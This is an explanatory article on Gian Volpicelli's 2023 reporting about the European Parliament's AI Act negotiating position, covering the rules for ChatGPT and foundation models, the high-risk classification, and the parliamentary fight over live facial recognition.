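# Gian Volpicelli's reporting on the European Parliament's AI Act position in 2023

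## Volpicelli, the AI Act and how Parliament reached its position

Gian Volpicelli is a technology journalist who worked for POLITICO Europe, a news organisation in Brussels, from 2022 to 2024. During that time the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, a regulation that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and that the European Parliament and national governments adopted in 2024. The Act sets duties for the makers and professional users of AI systems according to the risk each system poses. Parliament settled its version on 14 June 2023, after months of dispute over chatbots such as ChatGPT, which uses of AI should count as high-risk, and facial recognition in public places. Volpicelli covered these disputes as they happened, and a rival news service and two legal scholars have since cited some of his articles from that spring.

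### A technology reporter in Brussels

Volpicelli was a magazine writer before he covered EU policy. Roush (2022) reports in *Volpicelli hired by Politico to cover tech in Europe* that he held several jobs at the Italian outlet The Post Internazionale, including US and London correspondent, and freelanced for Vice. He joined the technology magazine WIRED as a contributing editor in 2017, and later worked there as a senior editor and as a senior writer covering technology and society. POLITICO Europe hired him in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

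Volpicelli's book *Cryptocurrency*, published in 2021 as part of a series of WIRED guides, covers the history of digital money and the ideas behind it. According to Penguin's author page, *Gian Volpicelli*, he was born in Rome and has covered subjects including assassination markets on the dark web, Bitcoin mining, killer drones and the regulation of AI.

Bloomberg News hired Volpicelli to cover European technology in August 2024 (Roush, 2024, *Bloomberg hires Volpicelli to cover Europe tech*), the same month the AI Act entered into force. He has continued to cover the EU's dealings with technology companies. His stories at Bloomberg Government include the EU's fine on Elon Musk's platform X in December 2025 and a theft of Commission data in March 2026.

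### What the Commission proposed in 2021

The Commission's idea was to regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, explains the idea with two products. Software that screens job applicants can do people serious harm, so it faces strict obligations. A spam filter faces none. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that pressed for changes to the proposal, and so writes as a participant.)

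The proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still uses these levels to explain the law. The law bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, which means grading people by their behaviour, social position or personal characteristics.

High-risk systems form the second level, and a company may sell them only if it meets a long list of requirements. One example is a program that sorts CVs for employers. *Three's Company* (2023), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists what the program's maker would have to do: manage the program's risks throughout its life, meet quality standards for the data that train and test it, document how it works, and design it so that a person can override its output. Before the first sale, the maker would also have to put the program through a conformity assessment, a check against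 the law's requirements, and enter it in an EU database.

Chatbots and deep fakes belong to the third level, where the main duty is to let people know that they are talking to a machine or looking at a synthetic image. The spam filter belongs to the fourth and lowest level.

*ChatGPT and the AI Act* describes how the proposal classified a system as high-risk if its provider intended it for one of the areas listed in an annex. This works well for a CV sorter, which has one purpose, but badly for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Volpicelli's March 2023 article was about this problem.

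His other subject was remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by bodily features such as the face, either live ("real-time") or from recordings ("post"). The 2021 proposal already contained a ban with multiple exceptions (Menéndez González and Mobilio, 2025, *Between prohibited risks and high risks*). Parliament argued over how many of those exceptions to remove.

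### How a proposal becomes law

The Commission proposes laws of this kind but cannot pass them. It sends its proposal to Parliament and to the Council, which represents national governments. Each works out its own amendments, and both must then approve the same text.

Two parliamentary committees shared responsibility for the AI Act, one for the internal market and consumer protection and the other for civil liberties, justice and home affairs. Two co-rapporteurs led the work, Brando Benifei of Italy, from the Socialists and Democrats, and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania, from the liberal group Renew Europe. Rapporteurs draft Parliament's amendments and look for wording that a majority can accept. In February 2023, for example, the pair circulated new compromise texts on prohibited practices, duties for high-risk systems and enforcement, just after hearing other members' views at a political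 meeting, according to IAPP's *Co-rapporteurs circulate latest AI Act compromises* (2023), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv.

The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for their group and advise its members how to vote. Kim van Sparrentak was the Greens' shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee, according to Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023).

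Once the negotiators have a text, the committees vote on it. If they approve it, it becomes a draft mandate, which the whole Parliament must endorse in plenary session before it becomes Parliament's negotiating position. A team of members then takes that position into the trilogue, where Parliament, the Council and the Commission try to agree on a common version. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act takes latest step through European Parliament* notes that some members of the two lead committees represented Parliament there. The talks take place behind closed doors, and IAPP's *Luca Bertuzzi on the EU AI Act's political deal and what's next* calls the process "fairly opaque", which helps explain why outsiders relied so heavily on reporters with inside sources.

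Parliament's vote in June 2023 set its opening position for negotiations and created no duty for any company or police force. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members adopted amendments to the Commission's proposal, and the file went back to committee for negotiations. There were now three versions of the AI Act, one from each institution, and Parliament's contained 771 amendments. Many people described the vote less precisely. Arnold & Porter's advisory, for example, explains the procedure correctly but opens with the statement that Parliament had voted "to pass" the Act.

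The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Parliament then had to vote again, on the agreed text, and approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Council approved it on 21 May. The text had changed a good deal during the process. On facial recognition, Menéndez González and Mobilio judge the final law to be closer to the Commission's and the Council's positions than to Parliament's.

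### From the Council's position to the plenary

The Council finished its version first, and Parliament missed its own target dates more than once.

- 6 December 2022: The Council agreed its position, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Bird & Bird's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's briefing, put Parliament's committee vote at the end of March 2023 and the plenary vote between 17 and 20 April.
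- April 2023: Members postponed a committee vote scheduled for 26 April. ChatGPT and similar systems had led them to reconsider their plans, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*.
- 27 April 2023: The political groups reached a deal on a common text.
- 11 May 2023: The two lead committees adopted the draft mandate.
- 13 June 2023: Members debated the text in plenary. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, argued for allowing remote biometric identification in certain situations, as Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying* reported.
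- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The first trilogue meeting followed the same day, according to Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*.

The April deal, which Mangin summarises in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*, settled most of the substance. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT would have to meet additional requirements before reaching the market; some members had wanted a separate law for them. A system would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant" risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so appearing on the Commission's list would no longer be enough. The police could use biometric identification on recordings only in cases of serious crime and with a judge's prior approval.

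Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* quotes a member who told Euractiv that the deal also required all the groups to support the compromise "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments". If they all did so, the committee vote would be a formality.

The compromise did not quite hold, and by the eve of the vote Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) was describing it as "rickety". The weak point was live biometric identification. The EPP opposed a ban, and the committees planned to vote on the issue separately. Benifei played this down in Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*, saying that the separate vote concerned "a point that is not part of the compromise" and that he expected a large majority for the rest.

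Volpicelli was right about the majority, but published accounts of the 11 May result differ. Biometric Update's trade report, *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*, mistakenly gives 57 votes to 36, with 10 abstentions, as the result for the whole bill. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists every member who took part in the final vote, and the names add up to 83 in favour, 7 against and 12 abstaining. Parliament's press release after the vote, *AI Act*, gives 84 in favour. The extra vote is unexplained, but 83 is the more reliable figure because it comes from the list of names and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) also reported it the day after the vote.

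The count of 57 to 36 comes from the separate vote on banning biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who led the Greens' campaign against biometric surveillance, announced that the committees had backed the ban by that count. His statement survives in a repost, Poliverso's *AI Act*. The confusion probably began when Biometric Update quoted Breyer calling the 57:36:10 vote a "historic breakthrough".

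Parliament was less divided over the AI Act than the 57 to 36 vote on the biometric ban suggests. The final vote of 83 to 7 looks more like a consensus with one contested clause. Of the 29 EPP members who took part in it, 26 supported the text even though their group opposed the ban. Only 19 members withheld their support, so many of the 36 who had just voted against the ban must have voted for the package that contained it. The Left was the only group with no votes in favour, with four members voting against and two abstaining.

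The committees' text went further than the April outline in some places. It would ban live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, predictive policing and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images. It expanded the high-risk list to include systems meant to influence voters and the recommendation systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users. It also set rules for "foundation models", Parliament's term for models trained on broad data at scale that can be adapted to many tasks. Five weeks later the EPP reopened the question of live identification in plenary.

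### Which of his articles can be identified

Two POLITICO articles by Volpicelli cover Parliament's work on its position. The first appeared in March 2023, when the committees were behind schedule and ChatGPT was the reason most often given for the delay. It argued that ChatGPT had broken the EU's plan to regulate AI. *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date*, an analysis by MLex, a news service that specialises in regulation, quotes this claim and the reason for it, that ChatGPT "can serve both the benign and the malignant". The analysis disagrees with the claim and attributes it to POLITICO without naming Volpicelli.

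The second article is dated 14 June 2023, the day of the plenary vote. Menéndez González and Mobilio cite its headline, "Forget ChatGPT: Facial recognition emerges as AI rulebook's make-or-break issue", and they too credit only POLITICO. They cite it with three other press reports to support a single remark, that biometric systems were among the "hottest issues" of the whole legislative process. They do not discuss the body of the article in their chapter.

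Both accounts are second-hand, and together they give only one headline, one central claim and half a sentence of reasoning. They are good evidence of how POLITICO presented each dispute to its readers, but much weaker evidence of Volpicelli's own judgement, because editors at most news organisations help write headlines. Neither work records whom he interviewed or what qualifications he added later in his articles.

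## ChatGPT, the high-risk list and the rules for foundation models

Volpicelli's March 2023 article was headlined "ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI". The fullest account of it comes from The European Conservative, a magazine that credits POLITICO but does not name him. According to the magazine, the AI Act was out of date before it became law because ChatGPT had too many possible uses for anyone to label it simply good or bad. The same program could write a poem, a business strategy or convincing disinformation. The magazine mixes its summary with its own opinions, so it is good evidence for the article's thesis but poor evidence for the details.

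### Why the law struggled with ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal classified a system by its "intended purpose". According to MLex, this meant the use the provider named in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. OpenAI did not have to name any high-risk use for ChatGPT, so it would have had few obligations beyond telling people they were talking to a machine.

Customers decide what a general-purpose model is used for. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that this left legislators with two bad options. If the duties began only when a customer put the model to a high-risk use, any bias or unlawfully collected data would already have spread into the products built on it. If every such model counted as high-risk because somebody might use it that way, the law would over-regulate. They proposed a separate "general-risk" category with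 its own duties.

Extending the existing high-risk duties to these models would not have worked well either. *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation* points out that many of those duties make sense only for a known task. A provider has to show that its data are representative and its system accurate, which it cannot do without knowing whom the data should represent and what the system should do.

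Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, saw no need for new rules. He told a parliamentary hearing on 2 March 2023 that the EU would not regulate ChatGPT "because it's a specific application" and because others would follow. His point was fair for the chatbot but did not address the underlying model, which other companies could build into their own products.

### Who was already debating the problem

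MLex objected to POLITICO's claim because governments had been discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out. The Council's record supports MLex. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the law in November 2021. France, which took the chair next, proposed extending some high-risk duties to such systems when customers used them for high-risk purposes. The Council kept this approach in December 2022 but left the details to a later Commission act, a decision Tudorache called kicking the can down the road. It postponed the details because governments increasingly disagreed about them.

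Parliament seems to have turned to the subject much later. Tudorache told Reuters in February 2023 that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) was "not going to be covered" in depth. Coulter and Mukherjee report in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* that members then wrote rules for it in 11 days. On 17 April Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material used to train their models. Axel Voss, a conservative member, wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission first, but the negotiators rejected this as too restrictive.

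The 11 days were only the last stage, however. By 17 March, according to MLex, the negotiators were already discussing separate rules for general-purpose AI. Regardless of how customers used their systems, providers would have to document how the systems behaved and assess the risk of misuse.

The gap was therefore already known when ChatGPT appeared, but ChatGPT changed the politics. Within weeks, members of Parliament who had planned to leave generative AI for another law were writing detailed rules for it, and they postponed a committee vote to do so. "Broke the plan" reasonably describes what happened in Parliament in the spring of 2023, but it leaves out more than a year of debate in the Council.

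### The idea of listing AI-written text as high-risk

The co-rapporteurs first responded by adding text generators to the high-risk list. PYMNTS, citing Euractiv, dates their compromise list to 6 February 2023. *Legal and Ethical Aspects of ChatGPT* quotes the entry, which covered systems that produce complex text from limited human input where the result "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". Its examples included news articles, novels and scientific papers. The entry exempted systems used only for text that a human reviews and for which a person or company takes legal or editorial responsibility.

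The idea was already ten months old, although Helberger and Diakopoulos called it a "last-minute addition" and The European Conservative also presented it as a new step. The co-rapporteurs included almost the same entry in their April 2022 draft report for the European Parliament, explaining that "AI authors" belong on the list because of their potential to deceive. Tudorache proposed the exemption for human review in June 2022, according to amendments archived by Parltrack. The clause received little notice until ChatGPT made it controversial.

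Critics objected to the entry for several reasons. *Legal and Ethical Aspects of ChatGPT* predicted that it would cover the writing assistant Grammarly as well as chatbots. Centre-right members complained that dozens of harmless activities would count as risky. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute thought the entry was too narrow because other general-purpose systems also posed risks. Helberger and Diakopoulos doubted that passing for human was the main danger, since a chatbot that nobody mistakes for a person can still give wrong legal advice or expose private data.

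The last objection seems the strongest, because it applies even to a well-drafted entry. Parliament dropped the idea in the April deal. Svenja Hahn, one of its members, welcomed a compromise that set "requirements for transparency and quality" without classifying the models as high-risk.

### What Article 28b required

Those requirements became Article 28b of the negotiating position, which applied to foundation models whatever their customers used them for. The full text is in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023). Before releasing a model, its provider would have to:

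- identify and reduce the harm that the model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- use only datasets that it had checked for suitable sources and possible bias;
- design and test the model for appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and for "corrigibility", which roughly means that people can correct it;
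- apply standards for saving energy and reducing waste, once such standards existed, and make the model's energy use measurable;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- set up a quality management system to ensure and record compliance;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI models also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Free and open-source models were not exempt.

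The copyright duty was milder than the early reports suggested. Coulter and Mukherjee wrote that companies would have to disclose any copyrighted material, but the adopted text required a "sufficiently detailed" summary, a term Article 28b did not define. The duty would still have changed what companies did. *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation* cites a Stanford University study that scored ten major providers against twelve of Parliament's requirements. The providers did worst on publishing information about copyrighted data.

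The same article finds two important gaps in Article 28b. The duty to manage risks covered development but not monitoring after release, although users and researchers keep discovering new abilities and flaws in models already on the market. The instructions were only for companies building products, even though millions of people used ChatGPT directly.

### A longer list with a way out

Parliament added uses to the high-risk list, including influencing voters and running social media recommender systems. It also made it easier for providers to avoid the list's consequences. The entries on voters and AI-written text date from the draft report of April 2022. Agence Europe reported at the time that the list would include AI used by political parties.

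A system could avoid the high-risk label through the "significant risk" test from the April deal, under which a listed use alone no longer made it high-risk. The provider would first assess the risk itself. According to Inside Privacy (2023), a provider that saw no significant risk had to notify the regulator, and could be penalized if it misclassified the system and put it into use.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, regretted that a business could decide its own system was not high-risk and so escape the law's main rules. In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations asked the negotiators to remove this test and return to the Commission's approach. They argued that providers would have an incentive to understate their systems' risk and that people harmed by a system would lose protection.

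Companies argued that an area on the high-risk list can include trivial tools. A program that sorts job applications by date is used in recruitment but has little effect on who gets the job. Companies also pointed to the cost of compliance. The Commission had tried to answer fears of over-regulation and, according to Kutterer, estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

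Both sides had a point, but the rights groups identified the more serious weakness. A provider saves money by deciding that its product is safe, and a regulator with many notifications to read may not catch a wrong decision until the product has affected people.

The final law kept a narrower exemption. It covers systems that do limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human decision, but never systems that profile people. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. The law also kept the entry on influencing voters but dropped the one on recommender systems.

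### Who owes what for a hiring tool

Suppose a software company licenses a language model from its developer, builds a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants, and sells the chatbot to an employer. Recruitment was on the high-risk list from the start, so all four texts put the heaviest duties on the software company. They differ most in what they require of the model's developer.

| Text | Model developer | Software company | Employer |
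|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | No high-risk duties; should cooperate with the software company | All high-risk duties | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs |
| Council, 2022 | High-risk duties adapted by a later Commission act, plus cooperation; exempt if it excludes all high-risk uses in good faith, or is a small or medium-sized firm | All high-risk duties | Broadly as in the Commission's text |
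| Parliament, 2023 | All of Article 28b, plus documents, technical access and help for the software company | All high-risk duties, unless the tool poses no significant risk | Also provide trained human oversight, inform applicants and assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| Final law | Documentation, information for the software company, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content; more for the most powerful models | All high-risk duties; a tool that profiles applicants cannot use the exemption | Oversee the tool, keep logs and inform applicants; only some employers, mainly public bodies, must assess the effect on rights |

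The software company needs the developer's help because it cannot check data it has never seen. The Commission expected the company to get the information by contract, which is hard for a small firm dealing with a large developer. Parliament's text required a written agreement on what the developer would supply, and made unfair terms non-binding if they were imposed on small firms or start-ups.

An employer might paste applications into ChatGPT instead of buying a special tool. Under Parliament's text, a company became the provider of a new high-risk system if it made a "substantial modification" to an existing one, and typing a question hardly counts as that. *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation* criticises this gap and suggests giving such employers some of the duties that come with high-risk systems, including human oversight. The final law instead gives the provider's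 duties to anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. This employer could therefore have all the duties that the software company has in the first example.

### From Article 28b to the rules in force

Parliament's rules for foundation models met strong resistance in the trilogue. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Airbus and Siemens had signed an open letter warning that the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

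The December agreement kept binding rules but divided the models into two groups. Kutterer, working from a leaked draft, describes the duties in the table as the basic level for every general-purpose model. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to society or the EU market, must also evaluate the models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the provider can contest this.

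Parliament won the principle that a model's developer has duties of its own, but the final law greatly weakened Article 28b. Only developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks, and the duty to register every foundation model was dropped. On copyright, the law goes further than Parliament did, because the public summary must cover training content in general. Kutterer doubts that the threshold for the most powerful models will last, since smaller models trained on more and better data can already outperform larger ones.

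The law left much of the detail to a code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. In March 2025, Benifei and other negotiators of the Act wrote to the Commission to object that a draft of the code made it voluntary to assess some risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. They said a code should not rewrite what Parliament and the Council had agreed. The Commission published the final code that July, and the duties for new general-purpose models began to apply in August.

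The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to listed uses such as recruitment from the same day, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company selling a hiring tool therefore has until December 2027 to comply with rules first proposed in 2021. The developer of the model inside the tool can already be fined under rules that were not in the original proposal.

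## Facial recognition and the plenary vote of June 2023

By June 2023 Parliament's political groups had agreed on rules for ChatGPT but were still fighting over facial recognition. On 13 June, the day before the plenary vote, Tudorache told members there was "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" on the rules for generative AI (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, official transcript, 2023). Volpicelli reported on the facial recognition dispute the next day in "Forget ChatGPT". IAPP's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act* also describes biometrics as the dominant issue in Parliament's debates that month.

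Like the other groups, the EPP wanted to ban constant surveillance of the public. It disagreed with them about whether police could use live facial recognition in emergencies, which was a narrower dispute than the speeches suggested.

### What Parliament's text banned

The student thesis *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Zulehner, 2024) distinguishes two uses of facial recognition. Verification compares a face with one stored image, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares a face with every image in a database, as when a camera checks passers-by against a police list. Parliament's ban was aimed at identification.

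The Commission had proposed banning only police use of live identification in public places, with exceptions. Parliament removed the exceptions and extended the ban to everyone, so a shopping centre could not identify its visitors this way. It kept the April exception for recordings, which allowed police to search them, with a judge's prior approval, to investigate a specific serious crime that had already happened.

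The text also banned three other biometric practices, which *Between prohibited risks and high risks* lists:

- sorting people by sensitive characteristics such as race, religion or political orientation;
- emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools;
- indiscriminate collection of facial images from social media or CCTV to build recognition databases.

For the first two, the Commission's main rule was that people must be told about the system. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that treating the problem as a lack of transparency could legitimise a practice with "little-to-no scientific basis". Job applicants who are told that software is reading their emotions could still be judged on inaccurate readings.

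### How the ban gained a majority

Early in 2022 Tudorache still opposed a full ban, saying that the police had a legitimate use for the technology. Later that year he told POLITICO that "the mood has changed" and that most of his group, Renew Europe, now supported a ban. According to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*, which relays the interview without naming its author, he explained that Renew had concluded that exceptions for the police would be very difficult to control.

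Renew was Parliament's third-largest group, and the Socialists and the Greens already supported a ban. National governments were moving away from one. According to the same report, some wanted to let the police use live facial recognition against any "substantial threat" to critical infrastructure, in addition to the exceptions the Commission had proposed.

### The case for exceptions

In early June, the EPP tabled plenary amendments that would have allowed live identification to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and catch suspects in serious crimes. Descriptions of the third exception differ. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, mention criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant, while Geoffroy Didier of the EPP spoke of offences carrying at least three years in prison. The Commission's original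 exception covered offences that were on the European arrest warrant list and had a maximum sentence of at least three years. The EPP was trying to restore the Commission's exceptions, so both descriptions are probably incomplete versions of the same rule.

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, made the group's main argument in the debate. "When a child goes missing, every second counts," he said, adding that 76% of abducted children who die do so within three hours. AMBER Alert Europe, a missing-children organisation, had used the same figure in a letter to members.

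The figure shows that a search has to be fast, but not how often live facial recognition would find the child, and Lenaers gave no example of it doing so. There is some evidence that the technology can help. *Between prohibited risks and high risks* says that it can locate missing people and cites an article about reuniting children with their families in India.

Other EPP members stressed the limits on the power they were asking for. Krzysztof Hetman wanted it used only on the decision of an independent court, and Pilar del Castillo Vera wanted a time limit as well. Javier Zarzalejos complained that opponents brought up China whenever anyone raised a legitimate concern about security. Didier accused the groups on the left of putting ideology before safety.

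### The case against them

Benifei told the plenary that these cameras had no proven benefit for public safety but proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error, especially for women, children and people who are not white. Barry Andrews of Renew said there had been "too many cases of mistaken identity" to give up privacy to the technology.

Patrick Breyer claimed that up to 99% of the suspicions facial recognition systems raise are false. He gave no source in his speech, but a figure that high is possible even for an accurate system. If cameras scan 100,000 travellers to find one child, and the software wrongly flags one face in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false matches. Even if it also finds the child, about 99% of its alerts will be wrong.

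How much false matches matter depends on what the police do with an alert. In a search for a child, an officer can look at the photograph and see that most matches are wrong. A false match in a search for a terrorist could lead to an armed arrest.

Breyer had a better argument against the exceptions themselves. Judges have thousands of people on wanted lists at any time, he said, so police would always have a reason to keep the cameras running. His objection applies mainly to the exception for criminal suspects. A search for one child ends when the police find the child, and a court can limit it to certain places and hours.

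Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, argued that "those who want to hide from AI systems will always find a way". He cited a Pentagon test in which eight soldiers fooled a detection system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes or dressing as a tree. This is weak evidence about facial recognition, because the system was designed to detect people rather than identify them.

Some members on the right opposed the exceptions too. Rob Rooken of the European Conservatives and Reformists, a group to the right of the EPP, warned that exceptions for finding terrorists and missing children would be extended to other people until everyone was under surveillance. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* quotes Markus Buchheit of the far-right Alternative for Germany, who called many EPP members "authoritarian" for supporting live facial recognition.

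### Whether the EPP broke the deal

The other groups also accused the EPP of going back on the April deal. During the debate, Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens asked the EPP's Andreas Schwab whether he thought it was right to stab his own negotiators in the back. Clare Daly of The Left said the EPP should be ashamed of "reneging on the hard hours of negotiation at committee".

Schwab replied that the EPP had also asked for a separate vote on the issue in committee, and that its position had been clear from the start. According to Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations*, which cites Euractiv, the April deal ruled out amendments but gave the EPP some flexibility on biometric identification. The EPP said this flexibility included the right to table amendments. An unnamed parliamentary official disagreed: "The agreement was no group amendments".

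The EPP had a reasonable case for its amendments, since Benifei himself had said before the committee vote that the compromise did not cover live identification. But the group had already obtained the exception for recordings in return for losing on live cameras, and Agence Europe reports that this is why the amendments surprised Parliament. The groups seem to have agreed that the EPP could vote against the ban, but not that it could reopen the question in plenary.

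### The vote on 14 June

Parliament rejected all the EPP's amendments on live identification, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. Press reports give different results, probably because members voted on several amendments:

| What the report describes | For the EPP position | Against | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to the live ban | 235 | 335 | Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso |
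| Live searches for missing children | 268 | 300 | The Irish Times |
| A recital saying that benefits can outweigh the risks | 233 | 327 | Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso |

A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose and creates no duties of its own.

The vote on the exception for missing children, reported in The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023), was the closest of the three. The exception would have passed if 17 members had changed sides. The EPP had fewer than 180 members, so nearly 90 or more of the votes for the exception came from other groups. This supports Schwab's claim during the debate that it had support well beyond his own group.

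Parliament then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* presents this as the vote for a full ban on live biometric surveillance, which makes the ban look far more popular than it was. According to Benifei, most EPP members supported the text even after losing on the exceptions. He criticized their amendments, saying, "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face."

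Tudorache defended the result as a balance between privacy and security, since the police could still search recordings. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, seemed to prefer the Commission's approach. She told the BBC after the vote that live facial recognition needed "strict guardrails" but could be used in specific cases such as terrorism or missing children.

### A missing child at a railway station

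Suppose a nine-year-old disappears at a busy station, and the police want to compare the child's photograph with every face that passes the station's cameras.

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, police could use live facial recognition for certain searches in public places if national law allowed it. They would need approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority, and would have to limit each search in time and place. In urgent cases they could start immediately and request approval during the search or afterwards. The EPP amendment would also have allowed such searches, and its supporters in the debate wanted a court to approve them.

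Parliament's text banned the live search, even if the police had evidence that someone had kidnapped the child. Officers could still watch the camera feeds themselves and circulate the photograph. They could run facial recognition on the station's recordings only to investigate a serious crime, so they could not do so if the child had wandered off. Even a kidnapping might not have qualified, because the text used a list of serious crimes from the EU treaties that includes human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children but does not mention abduction by itself.

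The final law allows the live search, again only if the country has passed a law permitting it. The police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they can register it later. They also need approval from a court or an independent administrative authority. If there is no time to get it, they can start the search and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

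In this case the police get almost everything the EPP wanted, with more safeguards than the Commission had proposed. The emergency procedure matters partly because, as Lenaers's figure suggests, a search that has to wait several hours for a judge may start too late.

### What governments won back

Live identification remained one of the hardest questions in the trilogue. In September 2023 Benifei named biometric surveillance as one of the two largest unresolved issues, according to Akin Gump's *Differing Views on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance in the EU AI Act* (2023). France and other governments wanted an exemption for national security. By November, EDRi was warning in a campaign article, *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023), that pressure from governments threatened Parliament's ban.

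The December agreement kept a ban on live identification by the police but restored three kinds of exception. The final law allows it for:

- searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

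The four-year minimum is slightly stricter than the three years in the Commission's proposal. Governments also got their national security exemption, because the final law does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for that purpose.

The negotiators announced the deal before the institutions had published the text, so Diritti Comparati's *Whatever it takes?*, a legal commentary written soon afterwards, had to rely on a press release and a list of questions and answers. Parliament's announcement said that police could search recordings only for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. When the wording became known, it no longer included the word "serious". Patrick Breyer of the Pirate Party objected to this change in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* and accused the EU of competing with China in "high-tech repression".

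Breyer's criticism of the rule on recordings was justified. The final law requires approval when police use facial recognition to search recordings for a suspect or convicted person, but they can apply for it up to 48 hours after starting. They need no approval to initially identify a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. The search must still have a specific purpose, such as investigating a crime or finding a missing person.

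Parliament kept more of its other biometric bans. The final law keeps the ban on indiscriminate collection of facial images. It also bans systems that use biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but allows police and border guards to use it.

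Tudorache welcomed the final law for linking AI to "the fundamental values that form the basis of our societies", EUbusiness reported. Zulehner is positive about the law overall but finds the ban on live facial recognition less strict than it looks, because its scope is limited and its exemptions are broad. That seems fair, since the ban now covers only law enforcement, while private companies have to follow data protection law instead.

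The bans have applied since February 2025, but each government decides whether its police can use the exceptions. In the June 2023 debate, Benifei said remarks by several interior ministers, including Italy's Matteo Piantedosi, were worrying. Italy's parliament had suspended facial recognition cameras in public places in 2021 and later extended the suspension to the end of 2025, with an exception for police who had the data protection authority's approval. Even without the suspension, the AI Act would require Italy to pass a law authorising live identification before its police could use it.
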